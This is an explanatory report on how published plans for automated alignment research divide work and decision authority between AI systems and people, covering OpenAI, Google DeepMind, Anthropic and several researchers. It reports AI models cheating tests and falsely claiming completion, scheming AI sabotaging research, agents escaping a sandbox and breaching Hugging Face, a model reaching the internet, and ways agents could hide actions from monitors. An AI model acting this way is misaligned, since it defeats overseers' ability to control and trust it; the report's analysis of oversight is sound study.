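# How published plans for automated alignment research limit AI decision authority

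## What is the difference between giving an AI research work and giving it decisions?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of it resembles ordinary testing. Researchers put a model under pressure, count how often it lies or helps with something harmful, and adjust its training until the count falls. Other parts are closer to theory, such as working out what evidence would justify trusting a system that knows more than the people who test it. Several AI developers plan to give much of this work to automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research, from proposing ideas to running and analysing experiments.

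Published plans for automated alignment research differ in what they let the AI decide. A developer can have an AI run a thousand experiments and still make every decision about them itself, or it can let the AI make those decisions and stop checking them. Research labour is the work of producing ideas, code, experiments and analyses, regardless of who decides what happens to them. Decision authority is the power to settle a question without a person's approval.

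### Why developers want AI to do the research

Few people can do alignment research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Researchers' time is also a bottleneck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe the usual routine as a slow loop in which a researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, then checks that the fix holds up in new situations and has not made the model worse at other things.

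Meanwhile, AI progress may speed up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI systems do most of the work of building more capable AI systems while safety work still depends on people. Those people would run out of time unless alignment turned out to need little labour or developers showed a great deal of restraint.

Carlsmith also has an argument that does not depend on a race. An AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research as well as the best human experts can be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability that still does what people intend), because the superintelligence would itself be such an AI. So if people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the research AI first and then have its help. He thinks this route is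 probably also faster, though he grants that even research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough.

### Why the AI researcher may not be trustworthy

The research is meant to establish the reliability of a kind of training, but the AI doing the research was itself trained that way. It could be scheming, meaning that it pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Carlsmith says a scheming AI could sabotage the research it hands over, or hold back its best ideas and let people believe it had none.

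Honest effort would not remove the problem, because many of the tasks are hard to check, meaning that people cannot verify the result much faster than they could produce it. A program that must pass a set of tests is easy to check, but an argument that today's training method will still work on a far more capable model may take as long to assess as it took to write.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on a narrower class of tasks, those that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors. One such task is interpreting indirect measurements. Developers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge how much those substitutes reveal. Another is combining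 evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that the next model is safe, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the AI's mistakes to be harder to find, since training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. They cite cruder examples from existing models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those lapses are fairly easy to catch, but the concern is about later ones in work that nobody knows how to grade.

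Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, with hypotheses, experiments and predictions that succeed or fail, and that people have a decent record of judging normal science. AI systems could do much of this work first, including experiments on how to check the more conceptual work that remains. Bowkis and colleagues could accept much of that and still object, because they are mostly concerned with the last step, where someone concludes from many individually sound experiments that a new model is safe. If that conclusion is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

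### Deference, handoff and corrigibility

Deference means relying on an AI's judgement without checking it. This differs slightly from giving away decision authority, since a manager who signs a report without reading it is deferring but keeps the authority. Deference can be partial, covering only some tasks, or full, covering research, risk management and strategy.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt describes full deference as people using and trusting the AI for everything, with no remaining safeguards that would protect them if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Both conditions come in degrees. A developer might accept an AI's judgement on some hard-to-check research and leave other fields to people, or rely on it completely for a few tasks and restrict it everywhere else. Greenblatt expects such task-by-task deference to matter well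 before anyone defers fully.

Writers use "handoff" in different ways. Greenblatt notes that some people use it to mean deferring to AIs. Carlsmith uses it for the stage when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research, and he stresses that an AI could do expert-level research long before that stage. In this report, handoff is the point at which a developer puts AI systems in charge of further AI development, including strategy.

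An AI is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it, modify it and shut it down. Greenblatt wants this of the AIs that take over. They should follow the orders of a designated group, tell it the truth, let it rewrite the specification of their behaviour, and neither manipulate it nor interfere with its power to do these things. So an AI can have wide authority and still be corrigible, at least in principle. It might settle thousands of questions a day without asking, and still let people overrule it or take the authority back.

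### Seven kinds of decision

The plans use different terms for the decisions they reserve or transfer. The following list is original to this report and is meant to make the plans easier to compare.

1. Which question to study.
2. How to study it, including what will count as success.
3. Whether to accept a result.
4. Whether to use the result in a real model.
5. Whether to train, scale up, pause or deploy a model.
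6. Whether to give an AI more authority.
7. Long-run questions of value and government, such as who should rule over what once AI systems are very powerful.

Suppose a company's chat model flatters its users. It praises weak business plans and drops a correct answer as soon as somebody objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is one of the failures that Chen and colleagues assigned to automated researchers, while people chose the tests.

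The company's automated researcher reads a month of complaints and ranks twenty problems by frequency and harm, with flattery third. The head of the research team chooses flattery as the problem to study because she thinks the two ranked above it have simpler fixes.

The AI then offers four approaches. The team chooses a test of 500 conversations in which a user insists on something false, and a training method that rewards polite disagreement. At the start, the model gives in in 40% of the conversations. The AI writes the code, trains sixty versions of a small model and reports that the best one gives in 6% of the time.

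Accepting that result is a separate decision. The small model may flatter users less, or it may have learned to contradict everyone. Two researchers read a sample of conversations, ask for another test in which the user is right, and accept the result when the model passes.

Using the method in the company's real model raises issues that the experiment left out. Customers may like the blunter model less, and a person in distress may need more gentleness than the test rewarded. The product team agrees to the change, except in conversations about mental health. A release committee then decides to deploy the altered model now instead of holding it back for more testing, and to delay training a larger model with the same method.

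Since the project went well, someone proposes letting the AI accept its own results on flattery from now on, with no researcher reading the sample. This is a decision about authority, and it needs different evidence. A good result shows that the AI can reduce flattery on a test, but it gives little evidence about whether the AI would report a bad result. The company's directors turn the proposal down.

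If most people eventually come to take advice from AI systems, someone will have to decide how far those systems may influence what people think of themselves, and whether companies, users or legislatures should set the limits. Experiments on flattery could not answer these questions, although an AI might write a useful briefing on them.

The share of the work an AI does is a poor guide to how much it decides. In this version, the AI did nearly all the labour. It sorted the complaints, designed the tests, wrote the code, trained the models and drafted every report, but it had no authority because a person made every choice. A small program that automatically releases any new model that meets a threshold does almost no research, yet it decides which models are deployed.

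### How early choices shape later ones

In a variation on this example, the team is busy, so it lets the AI choose the test and accept the result. The same people still make all the later decisions.

The AI picks the 500 conversations about false statements, which are easy to score, and none includes a poem or a business plan. After training, the model stands firm on facts but still tells amateur poets that their work is brilliant. The product team and the release committee see that measured sycophancy has fallen from 40% to 6%, and they approve the model. Nobody gave the AI a say over deployment, but it influenced the decision, possibly without intending to, by choosing what the number measured.

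Bowkis and colleagues describe the same mechanism in real research. Even a routine-looking job, such as automated testing for bad behaviour, involves many small judgements about what to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read a transcript and how to present the findings. These feed into larger judgements about safety. When AI systems start to invent the measurements as well, a flaw in one measurement carries over into all later research that tries to improve the score. In the late stage they sketch, people still evaluate the output, steer at a high level and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with its grants, but the AI systems make many of the judgements on which the safety verdict depends.

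Economists met this problem in companies long before. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and then picks her favourite, worth B to her. If she learns nothing but the subordinate has succeeded (probability e), she approves his favourite, which on average brings her only a fraction α of B. With g(E) as the cost of her own enquiries, her expected payoff is

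E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The subordinate has real authority in (1 − E)·e of cases, although the superior could overrule him in all of them. In the flattery team's case, if the AI always has an informed proposal (e = 1) and people understand one proposal in five well enough to judge it (E = 0.2), the AI's preference prevails unexamined 80% of the time. If the AI produces four times as many proposals and the same staff can understand only one in twenty, this rises to 95%, even though nobody's formal powers have changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and a developer in a hurry with a very productive AI would face both.

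Approving a proposal unread makes sense in their model because α is above zero, which means the subordinate's favourite proposal benefits the superior on average. A scheming AI could break that assumption. Its favourite proposal might harm the people who approve it, in which case they would do better to approve nothing.

Early choices can mislead a later decision even when people make all of them, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. One of the changes in training was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was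 slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout was complete. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a developer could count on seeing a failure within days and being able to undo it if the system were misaligned and much more powerful.

Formal authority still has value. A committee that keeps the right to decide can order another test or refuse to proceed until someone has read the transcripts. But that right is less useful when all the grounds for using it come from the AI. Greenblatt writes that it may be better to leave the highest-level strategic decisions to people, who would still take the AI's advice, but he doubts that this would notably reduce how trustworthy the AI has to be.

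### The range of plans

The published plans range from AI working under human direction to an explicit handoff. Those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are closer to the first. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer asks when a developer could justifiably replace its human safety researchers with AI. He calls it "passing the buck" when AIs do most AI research and development and human oversight has little effect on safety. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also cover a later stage, when AI systems take over strategy. Even then, Greenblatt would keep people in control of long-run questions, such as how Earth should be governed.

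## What do OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep for people to decide?

### OpenAI's plans from 2022 to 2024

Since at least 2022, OpenAI has planned for AI systems to do alignment research. That year Jan Leike, who worked on the company's alignment team, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is worth having. Researchers would build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, rather than try to solve every alignment problem themselves. They would then use that system to work out how to align more capable ones.

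Leike's case depended on people being better at judging alignment ideas than at having them, and he found judging them much easier himself. He wondered how good the best of a hundred, or even a million, AI-written ideas would be. People would choose among them, perhaps with help from an AI they trusted. If people couldn't recognise a good proposal even with that help, he argued, human researchers' proposals would be stuck too, because nobody would know which of those to adopt. This argument is weaker if the AI is scheming. A human colleague has little reason to hide a flaw from reviewers, but a scheming AI would have one, so choosing the most convincing of a million ideas might select one with a well-hidden flaw.

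Leike also saw that the plan could backfire by speeding up AI progress more than it sped up alignment, because day-to-day alignment research is much like other machine learning research. He thought that machine learning research would be automated anyway.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed that AI systems would eventually conceive, carry out and study new alignment methods, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing the results. OpenAI aimed to hand over almost all the cognitive labour. In one experiment on AI-assisted review, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments helped even when people had written the summaries to look plausible but be wrong.

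Leike and his co-authors admitted that an AI assistant's biases could spread into the reviews it helped with. They also worried that any model capable enough to be useful might be too dangerous unless it was already aligned, in which case alignment would have to be solved before the plan could help solve it. They set aside the question of whom AI systems should be aligned to.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher. OpenAI planned to run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had four years and 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then.

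The team first needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, with AI systems helping to evaluate one another. It would then use automated searches to check the trained model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

A footnote in the announcement said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This would have given outsiders some part in accepting the most important result. The announcement did not say who would decide whether the automated researcher was trustworthy enough to start work.

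OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before its four years were up. Leike left that month over concerns about the priority OpenAI gave to safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*. He now leads alignment research at Anthropic.

### The research intern and the planned researcher

OpenAI's present plan is broader, and alignment is one of the subjects an automated AI researcher would work on. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, set both dates in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research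 Intern Is Here*.

"Direction" and "supervision" may mean different things. Someone who directs an intern chooses the research question, but a supervised researcher might choose their own and report to somebody who can object. OpenAI does not explain the difference, so it's unclear whether the 2028 system would choose its own questions and methods.

OpenAI says that, for now, people choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth following up, and decide when to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These powers fairly closely match three of the seven decisions listed above: which question to study, whether to accept a result, and whether to train or deploy a model. OpenAI doesn't mention who chooses the method or the measure of success, a choice the imaginary flattery team left to its AI, which picked a misleading test. It also doesn't mention who may give an AI more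 authority.

The statement describes practice in September 2026 and contains no promise that people will keep the same decisions in 2028. OpenAI is more explicit about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. It does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it says the decision to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices.

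Later that month the company proposed international technical standards for such research. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a report in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until the conditions exist to do it safely. Its proposal includes rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Governments would decide whether to write the standards into law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models.

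### What the usage figures measure

OpenAI also published figures on how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. It sorted the agents' output with a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The taxonomy splits AI research and development into six phases:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
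- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and test runs, hardware, and serving models.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

OpenAI counted the tokens, or fragments of text, that agents produced for each kind of work. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown notably since. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens in August.

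That small fraction is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because token counts measure only length. An instruction to drop one project and give its computers to another takes a dozen words and may redirect a month of work, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. An AI could therefore make every planning decision in a company and still write very little about planning.

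The phases also classify work by its kind, regardless of who makes the final decision. If an agent writes a memo on which project to cut, the memo counts as Decide even if the director ignores it. Choosing the test conversations while writing code could count as Build, even though the agent making that choice has decided what counts as success.

The most quoted figure is that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for every person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the total for human labour. eWeek interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents and cautions against treating it as the number of researchers replaced. An hour of running time may produce a finished experiment or only failed attempts.

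Still, the figure gives some idea of how much work there is to check. A person who spent four hours a day reading the agents' work would have just under ten minutes for each hour the agents worked. Whether that is enough depends on the task, since a test result may take seconds to confirm and a long argument may take days.

OpenAI's figures on human intervention bear more directly on the question of authority. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the rest, an agent made all the smaller choices along the way. However, the figure counts fixing a broken file path the same as changing the direction of the research. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The intervention figure also doesn't cover the later decision about whether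 to use the result.

People at OpenAI may well make all the decisions the company describes, but these figures could look the same if they approved most proposals unread. It would help to know how often researchers reject an agent's recommendation and how much of the work they read before deciding. Anthropic comes closer to measuring this by rating how much of its research its models lead.

### How people have used the power to stop

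OpenAI used its power to stop work several times between July and September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, which involved a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

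A much larger interruption came after OpenAI agents escaped the isolated sandbox meant to contain them in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

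OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

People had the authority to stop the agents during the July attack, but they first had to know about it. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. The company later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system and found that it would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

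In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default for people who may be tired or unsure, because they can stop a run without proving that it is dangerous. But a sign that the automated stages dismiss may never reach a person.

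In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

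OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains how the company strengthened containment. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed.

Most of the public evidence that it was safe to resume training frontier AI comes from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

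OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base.

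These cases are good evidence that people at OpenAI can stop training or hold back a model even when doing so is expensive. But the warnings were fairly plain, since a model had either reached a forbidden network or done badly on a test. Stopping is harder when the tests look good and the only objection is that they may be measuring the wrong thing, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

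Stopping work on one model may also do little to slow research overall. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's risk framework. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss and implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

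### What a developer would have to show before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new complexities at each level of capability.

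The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training models, containing them and monitoring their behaviour. If a model learned to pass programming tests by editing them, the developer following these guidelines would use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training tasks, and would adjust the automated graders to penalise the trick. It would also keep the graders from seeing the model's written reasoning. Otherwise, training might reward reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors could no longer rely on that reasoning to reveal what the model was doing.

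The developer would also track how often the model recognises that it's being tested, and crossing a set threshold could block the run. It would attack its own sandboxes to find gaps, and store records of agents' activity where nobody could alter them. A live monitoring system would alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it could cause harm.

Automatic pausing gives software a little decision authority, because the software can stop a run without anyone's approval. A mistaken pause wastes time and computing power, but people can restart the run. Letting software restart it would be much riskier, since a mistake could put a dangerous model back to work.

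The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. For later stages, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during research, when alignment is least certain, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system as the model gains wider access.

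An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to either body. OpenAI's earlier policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed AI self-improvement among the capabilities the company tracks. It required safeguards for any system that reached the critical level, both during development and before release.

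Even if people make all of these decisions, much of the evidence may come from AI. OpenAI already uses its models to attack its sandboxes and investigate suspicious activity, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. The warning from Bowkis and colleagues about combining evidence applies here, so before relying on a safety case, a committee would need to check whether the model that attacks a sandbox and the model that monitors it share a weakness.

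OpenAI's most recent proposal would limit AI capability even if alignment succeeded. *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the criteria at the first threshold would focus on how reliably people can monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay published eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

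To set the thresholds, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower one. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models on the same text, but it does not measure how well people understand a model's work. The monitoring requirement would have to cover that.

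OpenAI's 2023 plan was for an automated researcher to align superintelligence within four years. OpenAI still wants the automated researcher, but it now says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It has not said which institution would make that decision for society, or what would happen if a competitor rejected the limit.

### Google DeepMind's plan for human judges with AI help

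Google DeepMind set out its technical safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues. They focus mostly on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think AI could plausibly speed up AI research and so produce better AI, in a cycle that would leave people very little time to notice new problems. AI might then have to take on more of the safety work. They say a developer could adapt their approach to build an AI that does safety research, but that is not its main aim.

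The method most relevant to decision authority is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Shah and colleagues look for ways to bring human reviewers' judgements closer to those of an ideal judge, who would understand all of an AI's reasons for an answer and have unlimited time to consider them.

One such method is debate. Suppose an AI recommends a training method that seems to stop a model from flattering users. A second copy of the AI argues against it and points out that the test included no conversations about poems. The first copy replies that the improvement carries over to poetry, so a human reviewer asks for some of those conversations, reads them and decides. The second copy has an incentive to point out the gap in the test, so she doesn't have to find it herself.

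Debate could fail if the argument is so long that neither copy can find the faulty step, or if the more persuasive side sways the reviewer. She still has formal authority in either case, but the AI systems largely determine which considerations she sees.

Shah and colleagues also plan for the case where the model is misaligned despite oversight. The developer would then limit its access and monitor its actions. Other AI systems could do much of the monitoring and pass suspicious cases to people. As at OpenAI, this saves human attention but makes people depend on the automated monitor to recognise what is suspicious.

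The paper doesn't specify when AI systems could take over the management of research or strategy, or what evidence would justify letting them accept their own results. This is understandable, since the plan's methods are meant to keep human supervision working. But the paper also doesn't specify what a developer should do if its reviewers can no longer follow the research even with AI help. The developer would then have to either slow down or rely on work that nobody has understood.

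Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research. As of 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold, the company's response plan went to senior bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for review and approval. The council could be asked to approve safeguards for a model that can do much of the company's research, but its approval would not determine which research decisions the model may make.

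## What does Anthropic keep for people to decide, and how does it measure the rest?

### A checklist from 2024

In 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, his personal view of what the company would have to do for superhuman AI to turn out well. He expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. *The Checklist* covers the whole period from the models of 2024 to a time when Anthropic would no longer make the largest decisions.

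Bowman divides the route into three chapters. The first, "Preparation", covers the period before transformative AI (TAI), which is roughly AI that could replace a person in any job that people can do remotely, including AI research. During this period, Anthropic would align its models well enough to get useful research out of them and add safeguards that hold even if a model is trying to do harm. Bowman thinks some risk of misalignment is tolerable at this stage, partly because people would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions.

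In the next chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", models are about as capable as human experts, and people can still loosely follow what they do. Automated researchers do much of the research on aligning far more capable models. By the end of the chapter, Anthropic needs a complete solution either to the core problems of alignment or to something almost as hard, such as corrigibility, that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. People's remaining job is to understand enough of the research to judge how well it is going.

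That job is much harder if the automated researchers are scheming. But developers who refuse to trust them lose the use of their best research tools, as Anthropic noted in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog.

Bowman left the list for the final chapter, "Life after TAI", empty. Models are broadly superhuman in that chapter, and he hopes Anthropic will have nothing left to do. He expects governments and other important organisations to be so involved that the company would have little need to make major decisions alone. If it still had such decisions to make, it should mainly aim to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, including some that may not exist yet.

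Until then, the safety teams would do the work and two other internal teams would look for their mistakes. The board, with support from the trust that controls Anthropic, would sign off on high-stakes decisions such as the release of a new frontier model. Bowman thought the board would decide reasonably but might struggle to convince outsiders of that. He wrote that the most obvious remedy was for Anthropic to commit to deferring to outside organisations, possibly government bodies, once some were competent enough.

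One of Bowman's forecasts already looks cautious. He expected that Anthropic would probably not trust early transformative AI with full access to change its code and infrastructure, so engineers' time would remain a bottleneck. By May 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers still direct and review the work, but each now has far more to review.

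### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt objected in a comment on the post that Bowman had no clear exit plan. As he read the post, Anthropic would solve alignment perfectly and then pass everything to the government. He doubted that Anthropic would find a perfect solution, since Bowman had listed no concrete research bets that might plausibly produce one. He also worried that, with alignment apparently solved and no further plan, the government might default to building wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

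Greenblatt thought companies should fill this gap because officials would probably ask the same technical people for advice, so a company's plan could become the government's. He would rather stop advancing AI capabilities for some years at about the level of top human experts, make those AIs trustworthy enough for people to defer to, and have them help work out what to do next.

In the discussion that followed, one reader thought Bowman was probably right that Anthropic's influence would shrink once governments became heavily involved, but that an exit plan would still be worth having. Another asked Greenblatt how he would align the AIs he wanted to defer to. Greenblatt answered that he had no amazing proposals and that the main plan was to do a huge amount of research with AI help. His exit plan therefore also depends on unsolved research, but he thinks the problem is easier than Bowman's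 because people can still roughly understand what an AI does if it is no smarter than they are.

Another commenter complained that Bowman had passed the hardest questions to outside institutions without asking whether they could answer them. The complaint is fair because legislators would probably get much of their advice about such systems from AI.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The Index is more relevant to AI decision authority than OpenAI's token counts because it also rates how much direction people gave Claude.

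The rating scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. For example, one task for a computer scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it.

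| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the choices and join the pieces together |
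| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied the scale to itself by examining Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. When it published the results, it acknowledged that its own models had rated the work. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or level 4, so at least 64% was at level 3. Anthropic found no work at level 5 in any area it measured.

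A single task shows the difference between collaborating and leading most clearly. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crash, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Claude did this in about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days of work. Its work here looks like level 4 by Epoch AI's definitions.

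If they had worked at level 3, the engineer would have picked the likely causes, told Claude which setting to test, read the result and chosen the next test. Claude might have written the same scripts either way, but at level 4 the engineer no longer decides how to investigate, only whether the crash is worth investigating, whether Claude's explanation is right and whether to use the fix. A level 5 system would make those decisions too. Mint describes an AI that would identify the problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

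Claude's explanation of the crash was easy to check, because people could see whether the jobs stopped crashing. If Claude led a study of whether a new model is honest, the study could receive the same rating, but the person approving it would have much less evidence to judge it by, because Claude would have chosen how to measure honesty, just as the AI in the flattery example chose a test without poems. So if the 26% is mostly debugging, people have given up far less authority than if it includes many safety evaluations.

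### Weaknesses of the ratings

The models that rated the work come from the same developer as the models that did it, and probably share habits of judgement with them. A shared mistake could push every rating in the same direction. A scheming model would also have a reason to understate its role.

Even an honest rater can judge only from the records. If a researcher discusses Claude's plan with a colleague at lunch and rejects half of it, the records may show only a request and a finished experiment, which looks like level 4. The rater could also overestimate human involvement, because a message reading "looks good" would count as approval whether or not its author had opened the file.

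Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The share of work at level 4 or above could have risen quickly after only a modest improvement in the models, if a lot of Anthropic's work in February was just below that level. Staff may also have chosen to supervise less closely because they were busy or because Claude had done well before. That would raise the figure even if Claude had not improved, although it would still transfer authority to Claude.

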